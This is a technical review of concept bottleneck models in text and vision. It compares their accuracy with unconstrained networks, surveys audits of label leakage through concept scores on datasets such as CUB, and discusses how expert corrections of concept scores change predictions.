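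## Text models with and without a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck slightly reduces a text classifier's accuracy when there are only a few broad labels. The loss is larger when some labels are rare or when the answer can be any word. Some larger language models seem to avoid the loss, but those that generate text make part of each prediction without using the named concepts.

### One gated design on four tasks

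Ranjbar and colleagues tested their gated adapters on four tasks, comparing them each time with the same pretrained network fine-tuned without concepts. They used RoBERTa and ModernBERT for classification, and Qwen2-7B, a generative model, to fill in missing verbs. These models are closer to a true bottleneck than ShifaMind is, because the label depends only on the gated concept values. The table shows averages over five training runs, or three for the verb task, with accuracy losses calculated from unrounded figures.

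| Task | Possible answers | Measure | Without concepts | With concepts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 topics | Accuracy | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.004 |
| Toxic comments | 6 labels, any number of which may apply | Macro-F1 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.016 |
| Emotions | 28 labels, any number of which may apply | Macro-F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.064 |
| Missing verbs | Whole vocabulary | First guess right | 0.527 | 0.508 | 0.019 |
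| Missing verbs | Whole vocabulary | Right verb in top ten | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.059 |

The rank argument explains some of this. Choosing among four exclusive topics takes at most three directions in feature space, and the news model has 56 concept channels at each of 12 layers. Choosing among many thousands of tokens can use every direction in the hidden vector. For the verbs, the concept path carries 768 numbers, fewer than Qwen2-7B's hidden vector has.

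The errors on verbs fit this explanation. With concepts, the model was slightly better on auxiliaries such as "been" (65.6% against 64.3%) but worse on other verbs (38.8% against 43.4%). In "we do not want to ___ hateful", where the missing word was "sound", the model's top guesses were "be", "feel" and "have", which were the right kind of word but not the exact one. A typical prediction also used about 546 of the 768 channels, too many for a person to read as an explanation.

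### Rare emotions

Most of the loss on emotions comes from labels with few examples. Rank can't explain the loss, because 28 labels need at most 28 directions. The table groups the emotions by their number of test comments and shows the average change in F1 from ordinary RoBERTa for two models. In the first, the encoder and adapters are trained together. In the second, the adapters are added to an encoder already fine-tuned on emotions and then frozen.

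| Test comments per label | Labels | Trained together | Added to a fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 8 | −0.124 | −0.049 |
| 100–249 | 12 | −0.046 | −0.001 |
| 250–499 | 6 | −0.033 | +0.002 |
| 500 or more | 2 | −0.029 | −0.002 |

The eight rarest emotions account for about 55% of the jointly trained model's drop in macro-F1 and nearly all of the other model's drop, which is only 0.014. Scores for individual emotions this rare are unreliable (grief appears in six test comments), but the pattern across the groups is clear. Micro-F1, which pools all predictions and therefore gives common labels more weight, falls only from 0.603 to 0.570 with joint training.

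### Where the loss on emotions comes from

Ranjbar and colleagues train their concept channels with five penalties, which favour small values, evidence concentrated in few channels, mostly closed gates, uncorrelated channels, and similar behaviour among tokens that activate the same channel. The penalties could plausibly reduce accuracy, so the study includes versions without them.

| Version | Macro-F1 on emotions |
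|---|---|
| RoBERTa without concepts | 0.523 |
| Adapters on a fine-tuned, frozen encoder | 0.509 |
| Adapters trained with the encoder, last layer only | 0.459 |
| Adapters trained with the encoder, all layers | 0.459 |
| The same, without penalties | 0.451 |
| Adapters on a frozen encoder with no fine-tuning | 0.380 |

Removing all the penalties leaves macro-F1 at 0.451, slightly below the full model's 0.459, so the penalties are not the main source of the performance loss. In a separate set of runs, Ranjbar and colleagues removed the penalties one at a time. The largest gain, 0.009, came from dropping the penalty that concentrates evidence in few channels, and this gain is within the variation between runs.

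The study's only ablation involving the gates dropped the penalty on open gates, which changed the score from 0.453 to 0.455. The gates themselves stayed in place, so the results don't show whether multiplying by a gate helps or hurts.

Joint training seems to be a larger problem than the concept layer's capacity. Starting from a fine-tuned encoder closes 78% of the gap, so the channels can carry most of what the classifier needs. The learning rate may be partly responsible. The published settings list a single rate of 0.00002 for the jointly trained model, which is normal for fine-tuning a pretrained network but low for new layers. For the verb task, Ranjbar and colleagues gave the new layers a rate 20 times that of the pretrained ones.

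The concept layer may have reached 0.509 by copying the labels. The encoder had learned the 28 emotions before the layer was added, so its upper layers, which this version mostly draws on, may already represent the labels, and 56 channels are more than enough to copy them. The small drop in score is encouraging for adding channels to an existing classifier, but it doesn't show that those channels are meaningful apart from the labels.

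### What the channels mean

Every prediction passes through the channels, but many channels lack a reliable name. Ranjbar and colleagues ran three automated audits on 300 of the names that language models had given the channels. Of these names, 65% passed at least two audits. One rejected name was "Politics", for a channel whose main evidence included "knee" and "Champions League".

They also removed the ten channels that most supported each emotion, which lowered the emotion's predicted probability by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.001 for ten random channels. This test is easy to pass, because removing the largest contributions to a sum is bound to change it, while most random channels contribute almost nothing. The version without penalties had a larger drop, 0.371, although its evidence was spread across more channels. The test confirms that the label depends on the channels, which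 the architecture already ensures, but gives little evidence about what the channels mean.

The toxicity model gives a more practical reason to have channels. Ranjbar and colleagues froze the trained model and learned a second set of gates, one for each concept and label, plus a small correction to each label's constant. They wanted predictions to depend less on which social group a comment mentions. Replacing one group's name with another had shifted the toxicity logit by 0.448 on average, and the new gates cut this to 0.236. F1 on the main toxicity label fell from 0.708 to 0.698. They didn't try the same gates on the ordinary network's features, so the concept layer may not be necessary for this reduction.

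### Concept targets that contain the answer

Choosing the concepts in advance gives every channel a name. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A sentence-similarity model scored how well each concept matched each training text. RoBERTa then learned to predict these scores, and a weighted sum of its predictions gave the label. The baseline is the same RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same datasets without the bottleneck. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

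| Dataset | Classes | Unconstrained | Bottleneck, original targets | Bottleneck, corrected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

With the original targets, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 4.5 to 5.0 points on three datasets and by 0.9 on DBpedia. The correction removes nearly all of this loss, but it uses the true class. It sets a concept's target to zero whenever the concept comes from another class's list. A favourable review that complains about the prices would therefore have a target of zero for "overpriced", even though the concept is present. Zhao and colleagues' image model also gains accuracy from such class-dependent targets.

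Ranjbar and colleagues retrained this model on AG News and measured how closely each concept tracks a single class. The model scored 0.82, compared with 0.51 for their own jointly trained adapters. Class-dependent targets would produce this higher score.

The concepts still have some meaning. Crowdworkers gave an average rating of 4.12 out of 5 for how well each concept fitted the texts that activated it most. When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced" on Yelp, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about prices. Neither test covers texts where the correction trained the model to ignore a concept that was present.

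### A written summary as the bottleneck

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) replaces the list of scores with prose. One language model reads a student's past answers and writes a summary of what the student knows. A second model predicts whether the student will answer a new question correctly, and its only information about the student is the summary. A teacher can read and edit the summary, but how the second model uses it remains opaque.

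The unconstrained reference is the same language model predicting directly from the past answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on simulated students doing arithmetic and on real students from Eedi, a dataset of answers to educational questions.

| Language model | Simulated, direct | Simulated, summary | Eedi, direct | Eedi, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56 | 61 | 35 | 38 |
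| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 65 | 65 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63 | 79 | 58 | 62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 78 | 67 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81 | 78 | 67 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 80 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 87 | 71 | 68 |

Berthon and van der Schaar report that accuracy with a summary is typically within 2% of direct prediction and often higher. That holds in nine of the fourteen comparisons, but in the other five, using the summary lowers accuracy by 3 to 7 points.

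The bottleneck probably explains little of the large gains for the Gemma models. All the models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so writing a summary let the weaker ones do some reasoning first. The small losses on Eedi are also weak evidence, because students answer about 68% of its questions correctly, and always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate as GPT-5 with a summary.

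The simulated students are more informative because their true knowledge is available. GPT-4o predicted 98% of answers correctly from a perfect description of that knowledge, compared with 80% from its own summaries. Text can therefore hold the information needed for prediction, and the difficulty is in working out what to write. Longer summaries narrowed GPT-4o's gap with direct prediction. Berthon and van der Schaar also trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model by rewarding it for summaries that led to correct predictions, and it soon surpassed GPT-4o. Its summaries described students' skills more accurately, but its rate of detecting specific misconceptions did not change significantly.

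### Models that generate text

No practical concept list covers everything needed to choose the next word, so generative models usually add a side channel. Sun and colleagues built such a model from Llama 3 8B, using each dataset's labels as the concepts. The news model has four concepts, one per topic. Four scores can hardly determine a sentence, so most of the word choice has to come from the side channel.

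To keep the topics out of the side channel, Sun and colleagues train a small classifier to predict the topics from the side channel, and train the side channel to make the classifier fail. On news, this raised the share of generated texts that matched the user's chosen topic from 52% to 85%. The named concepts gained control over the topic but not over the rest of the text.

The baseline is Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on the same data. The comparison uses perplexity, which here measures how hard a text is for the original Llama 3 8B to predict. Lower scores are better.

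| Dataset | Ordinary model | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Sun and colleagues consider these scores similar because the perplexity of broken sentences can reach about 500. Still, perplexity nearly doubles on Yelp. It is also measured on text that each model generated, so it reflects fluency rather than how well the model predicts real text, and it can't be used to estimate how much a bottleneck hurts performance.

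### Steerling-8B and its residual

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept module built in from the start of training. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, describes a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. For each token, the module splits the network's hidden vector h into three parts:

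h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, û is the same kind of sum for the unnamed concepts, and ε is the residual that neither captures. A linear output layer turns h̄ into a logit for each possible token, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions from the three parts.

In Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, substituting the definition of ε into the sum gives h̄ = h. When the finished model runs normally, the output layer therefore receives the same vector it would without the module. The equations don't support the paper's claim that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Any pressure to use the concepts comes from training, where Guide Labs randomly drops the residual and sometimes replaces predicted concepts with annotated ones.

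The company reports that concepts supply 88% of the output on average, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. It is also based on the absolute sizes of the contributions, so it can be high even when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 91%, although the net logit equals the residual's contribution.

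Guide Labs also tried removing the residual from a one-billion-parameter model, so that all of the output had to pass through the concepts, named or unnamed. The model lost enough capability that the company kept the residual. This result is more relevant for anyone who wants a strict bottleneck, although even this version had unnamed concepts.

For models with the residual, Guide Labs trained a series of smaller models with and without the module, using the same data and training method. It concludes that the module makes text prediction worse by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The evidence for large models is indirect, because the largest of these runs with concepts used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's computing power. In the smallest models, the concept library made up as much as 89% of the parameters, which raised their loss and made the improvement at larger sizes look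 steeper. The fitted curves imply that an ordinary left-to-right model would eventually predict text better with the module than without it, but this is probably an artefact of those small models.

Guide Labs compares its full-size model, Steerling-8B, with other organisations' models of similar size. Its average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of theirs, although they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is a respectable result for the computing power used, but it doesn't isolate the concept module's effect on accuracy. The other models had different training data, and Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks, whereas most language models generate one token at a time. Measuring that effect would require an eight-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept module.

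## Audits of where a bottleneck's accuracy comes from

Researchers audit bottleneck models to find out how much of their accuracy comes from the concepts and how much from leakage. They compare a model's accuracy with what the true concepts allow, predict the label from the displayed scores alone, hide parts of the image, or replace the concepts with nonsense.

### The first demonstrations

The earliest audits came out within a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) trained knee x-ray models with only one of the ten findings in the concept layer and compared them with a label predictor that received the finding's true value. The table gives the typical error in arthritis grades, and its middle column gives the range over the ten findings.

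| Model | One finding | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Label predictor given true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With a single finding, the joint bottleneck predicts the grade far more accurately than the true value of that finding allows. Its best error equals the 0.44 of Koh and colleagues' unconstrained networks, so the one number labelled with that finding held most of the information about the grade that those networks extracted. With all ten findings, the true values give an error of 0.16, which is lower than the joint bottleneck's, so the full model's accuracy is limited mainly by mistakes in predicting the findings.

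Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in sequential training too. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer to both was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, whereas the true concept values would give 50%.

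The first network had never seen a 4, so its scores can't have measured resemblance to one. But the scores varied slightly from image to image, and both correlated at about −0.7 with the main dimension along which the digits differ. That dimension alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the label says whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive, and the model has concepts for only two of them. Those two concepts alone allow at most 75% accuracy, the same ceiling as in the Trigonometry task, but jointly trained models exceeded 90%. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't help much, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept and the other two scores still contained information about it. Some mixing of information between scores remained even when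 the model had all three concepts.

Havasi and colleagues identified two reasons why hard scores are less accurate than soft ones. Some concepts are missing, and most models predict each concept separately. Suppose a model can't determine whether an animal has fur or scales, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Treating the two as independent implies a 25% chance that the animal has both. A label predictor trained on soft scores can learn that two scores of 0.5 mean "one or the other", but one trained on hard values can't. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one at a time, each from the image and the concepts before it. Part of the advantage of soft scores thus comes from a legitimate use of uncertainty, and a better hard model can recover that part.

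Hard scores stop the simplest leaks. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy from soft scores on two synthetic datasets whose concepts are uninformative by design. Rounding the scores lowered accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

### A leakage score for each concept

Later work turned these comparisons into a measurement. Moreau and colleagues, in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use

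leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ is the predicted score, c is the concept's true value and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. If knowing whether a patient truly has a fever removes 20% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and the fever score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. A similar formula measures how much one score reveals about another concept beyond their real correlation.

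In a jointly trained news classifier, Moreau and colleagues found more label leakage in concepts that the model predicted poorly. Scores that leaked more about the label also leaked more about other concepts. The leakage measure is computed on one score at a time, so it can miss information carried by scores in combination. For example, if the "fur" and "tail" scores rise and fall together at random but their difference separates cats from dogs, each score alone reveals little about the label, and the measure mostly misses the leak.

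### Per-image and per-species labels

The most detailed audit so far, Saralajew and colleagues' *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, begins with the annotations. CUB's 112 concepts have two sets of annotations. In the original set, one crowdworker per photograph recorded which concepts were present and rated how certain each answer was. Most researchers use Koh and colleagues' version, which gives every photograph of a species the same answers, decided by majority vote.

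The species labels and the crowdworkers' answers agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that the crowdworkers were certain of raises this to 84% and discards almost half the data, so doubtful answers are not the main cause of the disagreement. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the crowdworker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent. This can happen when only the females of a species have a certain colour. In the rest, the crowdworker didn't see a concept that the species label marks as present, often because the relevant part was out of view.

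With per-species labels, each species has one fixed list of 112 answers, so a model that recognises the species from any cue can reproduce the whole list without detecting features of the beak or wings. A model that predicted exactly what the crowdworkers saw would score only about 82% against these labels. The models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on them score about 95%, which they could reach only by predicting what is typical of the species.

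When concepts are labeled per image, a classifier can't use a lookup table to match each species to one fixed set of labels, because two photographs of the same species can have different labels. Saralajew and colleagues gave the true per-image labels to three kinds of classifier, and the best identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. Papers on bottleneck models commonly report more than 70% on the same photographs. This suggests that about half of those models' accuracy comes from something other than the annotated concepts.

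A model without leakage can score above 37.5%, because the annotations are noisy. If two species differ only in wing colour and crowdworkers record the wrong colour 30% of the time, a classifier that receives their answers is right 70% of the time. A network that learns wing colour from thousands of these answers can average out the mistakes, and may then be right almost every time using only wing colour. The per-concept formula would report a leakage of 0.88 for this network, although its wing-colour score represents only wing colour. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat 37% as the middle of a "reference band".

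### Predicting the species from the displayed scores

The next test doesn't depend on how good the annotations are. Saralajew and colleagues trained an ordinary joint bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a displayed probability. They then froze both models and fitted linear probes to predict the species from the displayed scores alone. The table gives species accuracy in per cent.

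| Model | Concept labels | Model's own prediction | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings | Per image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | Per image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
| Concept embeddings | Per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Joint bottleneck | Per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |

With per-image labels, the embedding model's displayed scores fall 15.3 points short of its own predictions. A probe on the vectors closes the gap, so the vectors contain the missing information and the probing method can recover it. This supports Debot and Marra's view that the vectors act as a side channel.

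The 7.2-point gap with per-species labels is less conclusive. The joint bottleneck has gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points, even though its label predictor has no input besides the scores. Those gaps probably show how far a probe fitted afterwards can trail a label predictor trained together with the encoder. The 7.2-point gap is only twice the larger of these, while the 15.3-point gap is more than four times as large.

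Rounding the scores affects accuracy differently for each kind of label. With per-species labels, accuracy barely drops, because 112 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a species. Saralajew and colleagues checked this without a trained label predictor. They picked the species whose list was closest to the embedding model's rounded scores, and this was right 70.5% of the time. Rounding is a common remedy for leakage, but it can't help when the correct concept values identify the species.

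With per-image labels, the joint bottleneck's rounded scores still support 52.1% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for the annotations it was trained on. The network may have averaged out the crowdworkers' mistakes, as in the wing example, or the label loss may have pushed some scores across the threshold to help identify the species. The probes can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How much of the image each score can use

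Saralajew and colleagues then varied the models' design to find out how species information gets into the scores. In their main comparison, they replaced an ordinary encoder, ResNet-50, with versions of BagNet, a network that computes features separately for each small, overlapping patch of the image. A concept's score is its best match anywhere in the image, so with BagNet-33 it depends on a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image.

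All but one of the models in the table were trained only to predict the concepts, using per-species labels. A linear probe then predicted the species from these models' frozen concept scores.

| Encoder | Training | Patch width in pixels | Concept accuracy, % | Species accuracy from scores, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Concepts only | Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | Concepts only | 33 | 90.4 | 42.8 |
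| BagNet-17 | Concepts only | 17 | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | Concepts only | 9 | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet-33 | Concepts and species | 33 | 70.6 | 55.0 |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet-50's scores comes from outside a small patch. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is harder to interpret because the encoders differ in more than patch size, and small patches also make the concepts themselves harder to predict. A patch nine pixels wide can't show the shape of a beak, for example. The experiments also omit some combinations of design choices. For instance, they use joint training only with BagNet-33, so they don't show how much it would add to ResNet-50.

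The last row is a cleaner comparison because only the training changes. Adding the label loss to BagNet-33 raises species accuracy by 12 points and lowers concept accuracy by 20. The gain in species accuracy came from making the scores less accurate as descriptions of the birds, which is the conflict between losses expected from the gradients.

BagNet-33's 42.8% accuracy is close to the 37.5% from true concepts, which Saralajew and colleagues take as a sign that they have closed the main routes for extra information. But BagNet-33 learned per-species labels, whose true values identify every species, while the 37.5% comes from per-image labels. When BagNet-33 learns per-image labels, its scores give only 25.2% accuracy. It may have lost useful concept information along with the shortcuts.

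A raw concept score is the product of the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. In a smaller experiment, fixing both lengths at 1 in a standard bottleneck barely changed concept accuracy (82.8% to 81.6%) but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that the lengths carry species information. However, the change also confines every score to between −1 and 1, so the label predictor receives inputs that differ much less, and some of the drop may be due to a training problem.

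### Whether a score responds to the part it names

A "wing colour" score could be accurate and still depend on the bird's head. Margeloiu and colleagues checked concept scores with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. The map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" did not single out the leg. They cautioned that the mapping methods might be at fault.

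BagNet avoids that doubt, because each score comes from a known patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct body part.

| Concepts about the | Trained on per-species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With per-species labels, the model often predicts wing and body concepts from the head. The head is the most distinctive part of many birds, and identifying the species from it is enough to predict all the other concepts. Per-image labels reduce this reliance on the head but don't eliminate it, and they change almost nothing for tails and legs.

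Researchers can run a similar test on any model by hiding part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept refers to and measured the change in the concept's score. For the concept embedding model, the score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user could therefore cover the wing and see the predicted species change while the wing scores stayed almost the same.

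Blurring the part lowered BagNet-33's score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. Most of this drop came from the head, where the score fell by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for other parts. The embedding model used a different encoder and uncropped photographs, so the drops are best compared within each model.

Bottleneck models can learn to predict concepts from the correct part of an image when the training data favor doing so. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) made images of three playing cards, with the individual cards as concepts and the poker hand as the label. When the cards varied freely, 70 to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the correct card, compared with a third if it were spread evenly across the cards.

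Furby and colleagues then gave each kind of hand a fixed set of three cards, much as CUB gives each species a fixed list. The two, three and four of hearts now always appeared together, so the model could not learn which symbols belonged to which concept. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but the predictions for most concepts no longer depended on the right card. These results also rely on saliency maps, but the mapping method was the same for both datasets, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The poor grounding on CUB therefore comes at least partly from its labels, and may not carry over to datasets in which concepts vary from image to image.

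### Concepts that mean nothing

If accuracy depends on what the concepts mean, replacing them with meaningless ones should greatly reduce it. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on a small scale by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images and defining each "concept" by which side of a boundary an image falls on. The table shows the percentage accuracy of these concepts in separating odd digits from even ones. A network that reads the pixels directly gets 99%.

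| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

Even hard values work surprisingly well, because a hundred arbitrary yes-or-no answers say a lot about where an image lies among the others.

Tapli and colleagues ran a larger version on 100 ImageNet classes. In one test they replaced sensible phrases with 2,500 random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and in another with terms from an encyclopedia article on Roman law. An image–text model assigns a similarity to any picture and any string, so nonsense still produces training targets for the concept layer. With a linear concept layer, accuracy stayed above 85%, about the same as with sensible phrases. The 2,500 strings outnumber the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 encoder, so a linear label predictor could have recovered nearly everything in those features.

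With a hidden layer in the concept encoder, random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. Tapli and colleagues take this as evidence that their non-linear model depends on its concepts, and it does depend on them more than the linear model does. But accuracy fell only from about 85% to around 60%, and guessing would give 1%. A large part of the model's accuracy therefore doesn't require meaningful concepts, and the experiment can't show how much of the rest depends on their meaning when the concepts are sensible.

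Far fewer random concepts may be enough than the number of features suggests. Schmalwasser and colleagues, in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider features that vary in only m independent directions, so that a feature vector a equals Uz for some list z of m numbers. Random concepts give the scores c = σ(Pa), where P is a matrix of random numbers and σ is any squashing function that can be undone. With at least m concepts, the label predictor can recover the original features exactly:

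a = U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c)

The symbol † marks the pseudoinverse, which here solves linear equations for z. If 2,048 features varied in only 100 directions, 100 random concepts would therefore preserve all their information. Real features fit this description only roughly, but Schmalwasser and colleagues confirm that random concepts reach competitive accuracy on standard image datasets.

They also argue that concept scores can be wrong even without leakage. Some models learn concepts from a separate collection of images, where the same concept may look different. Others learn from an image–text model that makes consistent mistakes, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. Random mistakes in the training targets tend to cancel out, but consistent ones affect what the score measures.

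Tapli and colleagues propose a measure for rejecting bad concept lists before training. It is based on entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out for each image and high when all of them score about the same. On the ImageNet classes with SAIL, the measure separates sensible phrases from Roman law terms (3.66 against 4.50), but with CLIP the two are practically equal (4.479 and 4.480), and on CUB the legal terms score slightly better than real bird attributes. The measure therefore can't replace testing a model trained on nonsense concepts.

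### When leakage may be legitimate

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage on the grounds that concept lists can be incomplete, and he illustrates this on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks little, identifies 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid with 500 extra unlabelled units reaches 73.3% when training also rewards it for predicting the right species from corrected concepts.

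He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires the rest of the representation, R, to supply what the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second, localisation, requires that everything a concept contributes to the label is in the part of the representation that a correction changes. Correcting "fever" would then change everything the model derives from fever and leave the other information unchanged. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that localisation is hard to enforce directly, but suspects that the extra training term encourages it, because reading a concept from the place where corrections appear is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

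By the usual measures, his hybrid looks as interpretable as the independent model. Its concept scores have an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.939 for the independent model. Of the five largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 are the same in both models. That overlap is 4.5 between two independent models with different random seeds, but only 2.0 between the independent model and a hybrid trained without the extra term.

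The comparison of weights is good evidence that the hybrid uses its named concepts sensibly. It is weaker evidence that those concepts explain its predictions, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The hybrid is 26 points more accurate than the independent model, and a user who reads the 22 scores cannot see where that advantage comes from. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the alternative is an equally partial explanation from a much less accurate model. This reply is persuasive for someone who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them, but less persuasive for an auditor who has to establish why the model reached a particular answer.

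He concedes that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, and that leaked information may mislead when the data change. He regards reliance on accidental cues, or shortcut learning, as a general problem of neural networks that researchers should study separately. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead classifies leakage as a kind of shortcut learning. The bird heads suggest that the two are hard to separate in practice, since the same cue reveals the species and fills in the wing and body scores.

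This defence applies to the usual results on CUB if the labels are per-image, because the concept list is then incomplete. It doesn't apply with per-species labels and all 112 concepts. That list is complete by construction, as Espinosa Zarlenga himself notes, so missing concepts can't justify extra information. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign when the list is incomplete, but want researchers to find out where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. They recommend publishing the accuracy of a probe on the displayed scores alongside the model's own accuracy, which requires no new annotations and little computing time.

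## Accuracy after a person corrects the concepts

Bottleneck cost compares the accuracy of a bottleneck model and an unconstrained model without human help. A person can also correct the bottleneck model's concept scores, and its accuracy after those corrections is a separate measure. An unconstrained model has no concept scores to correct, so its accuracy doesn't change. In the bird experiment of Koh and colleagues, the independent bottleneck identified 76.0% of the birds and the unconstrained network identified 82.7%, so the bottleneck would be more accurate if corrections raised its accuracy by more than 6.7 percentage points.

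*Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines the gain from correction as accuracy with at most b concepts corrected per input, minus accuracy with none. The limit b matters because few people will check 112 concepts for every photograph. A fair comparison must also count the person's effort. Corrections help most when the concepts are easier to judge than the label, for example when someone can see a wing's colour but can't name the species.

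### One correction in each form

Suppose the pneumonia model scores crackles at 0.2, and a doctor who has heard them sets the score to 1. In a weighted sum, this change of 0.8 adds 2.4 to the logit for every patient. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, write the general rule as

Dⱼ(x) = (cⱼ − qⱼ(x)) wⱼ

where qⱼ is the predicted score of concept j, cⱼ its true value and wⱼ its weight.

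In a concept embedding model, the same correction replaces a mixture of two vectors with the "present" vector alone. The logit then changes by

0.8 × w · (c⁺(x) − c⁻(x))

where w is the list of label weights for the numbers in the crackles vector. The two vectors depend on the doctor's note, so the effect differs between patients. If the weights turn c⁺ into 2.5 and c⁻ into −0.5, the logit rises by 2.4. For a patient whose vectors give 0.6 and 0.4, it rises by only 0.16, and if c⁻ gives the larger value, confirming the crackles makes pneumonia look less likely. Nothing in the formula rules this out.

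| Form | What changing crackles from 0.2 to 1 does to the logit |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds 0.8 × the weight of crackles, for every patient |
| Weighted sum with a side channel | The same, but the side channel usually keeps its old contribution |
| Concept embeddings | Adds 0.8 × the difference between the two vectors' contributions |
| Input-dependent weights | Adds 0.8 × this patient's weight, if the weights are not recomputed |
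| A choice among M linear formulas | Adds 0.8 × the weight in the selected formula |
| A gate on each concept channel | Adds weight × change if the doctor edits the gated value; editing the raw value can also move the gates on other concepts |
| Scores on a separate branch | Nothing |

The last row describes the ShifaMind system of Sved and Lu, so its corrected accuracy equals its uncorrected accuracy, however good the doctor is.

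### The first correction curves

Koh and colleagues simulated the expert with a program that looks up the true value of any concept. For the knee x-rays, they corrected the ten findings in a fixed order chosen using validation data. Correcting two findings cut the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

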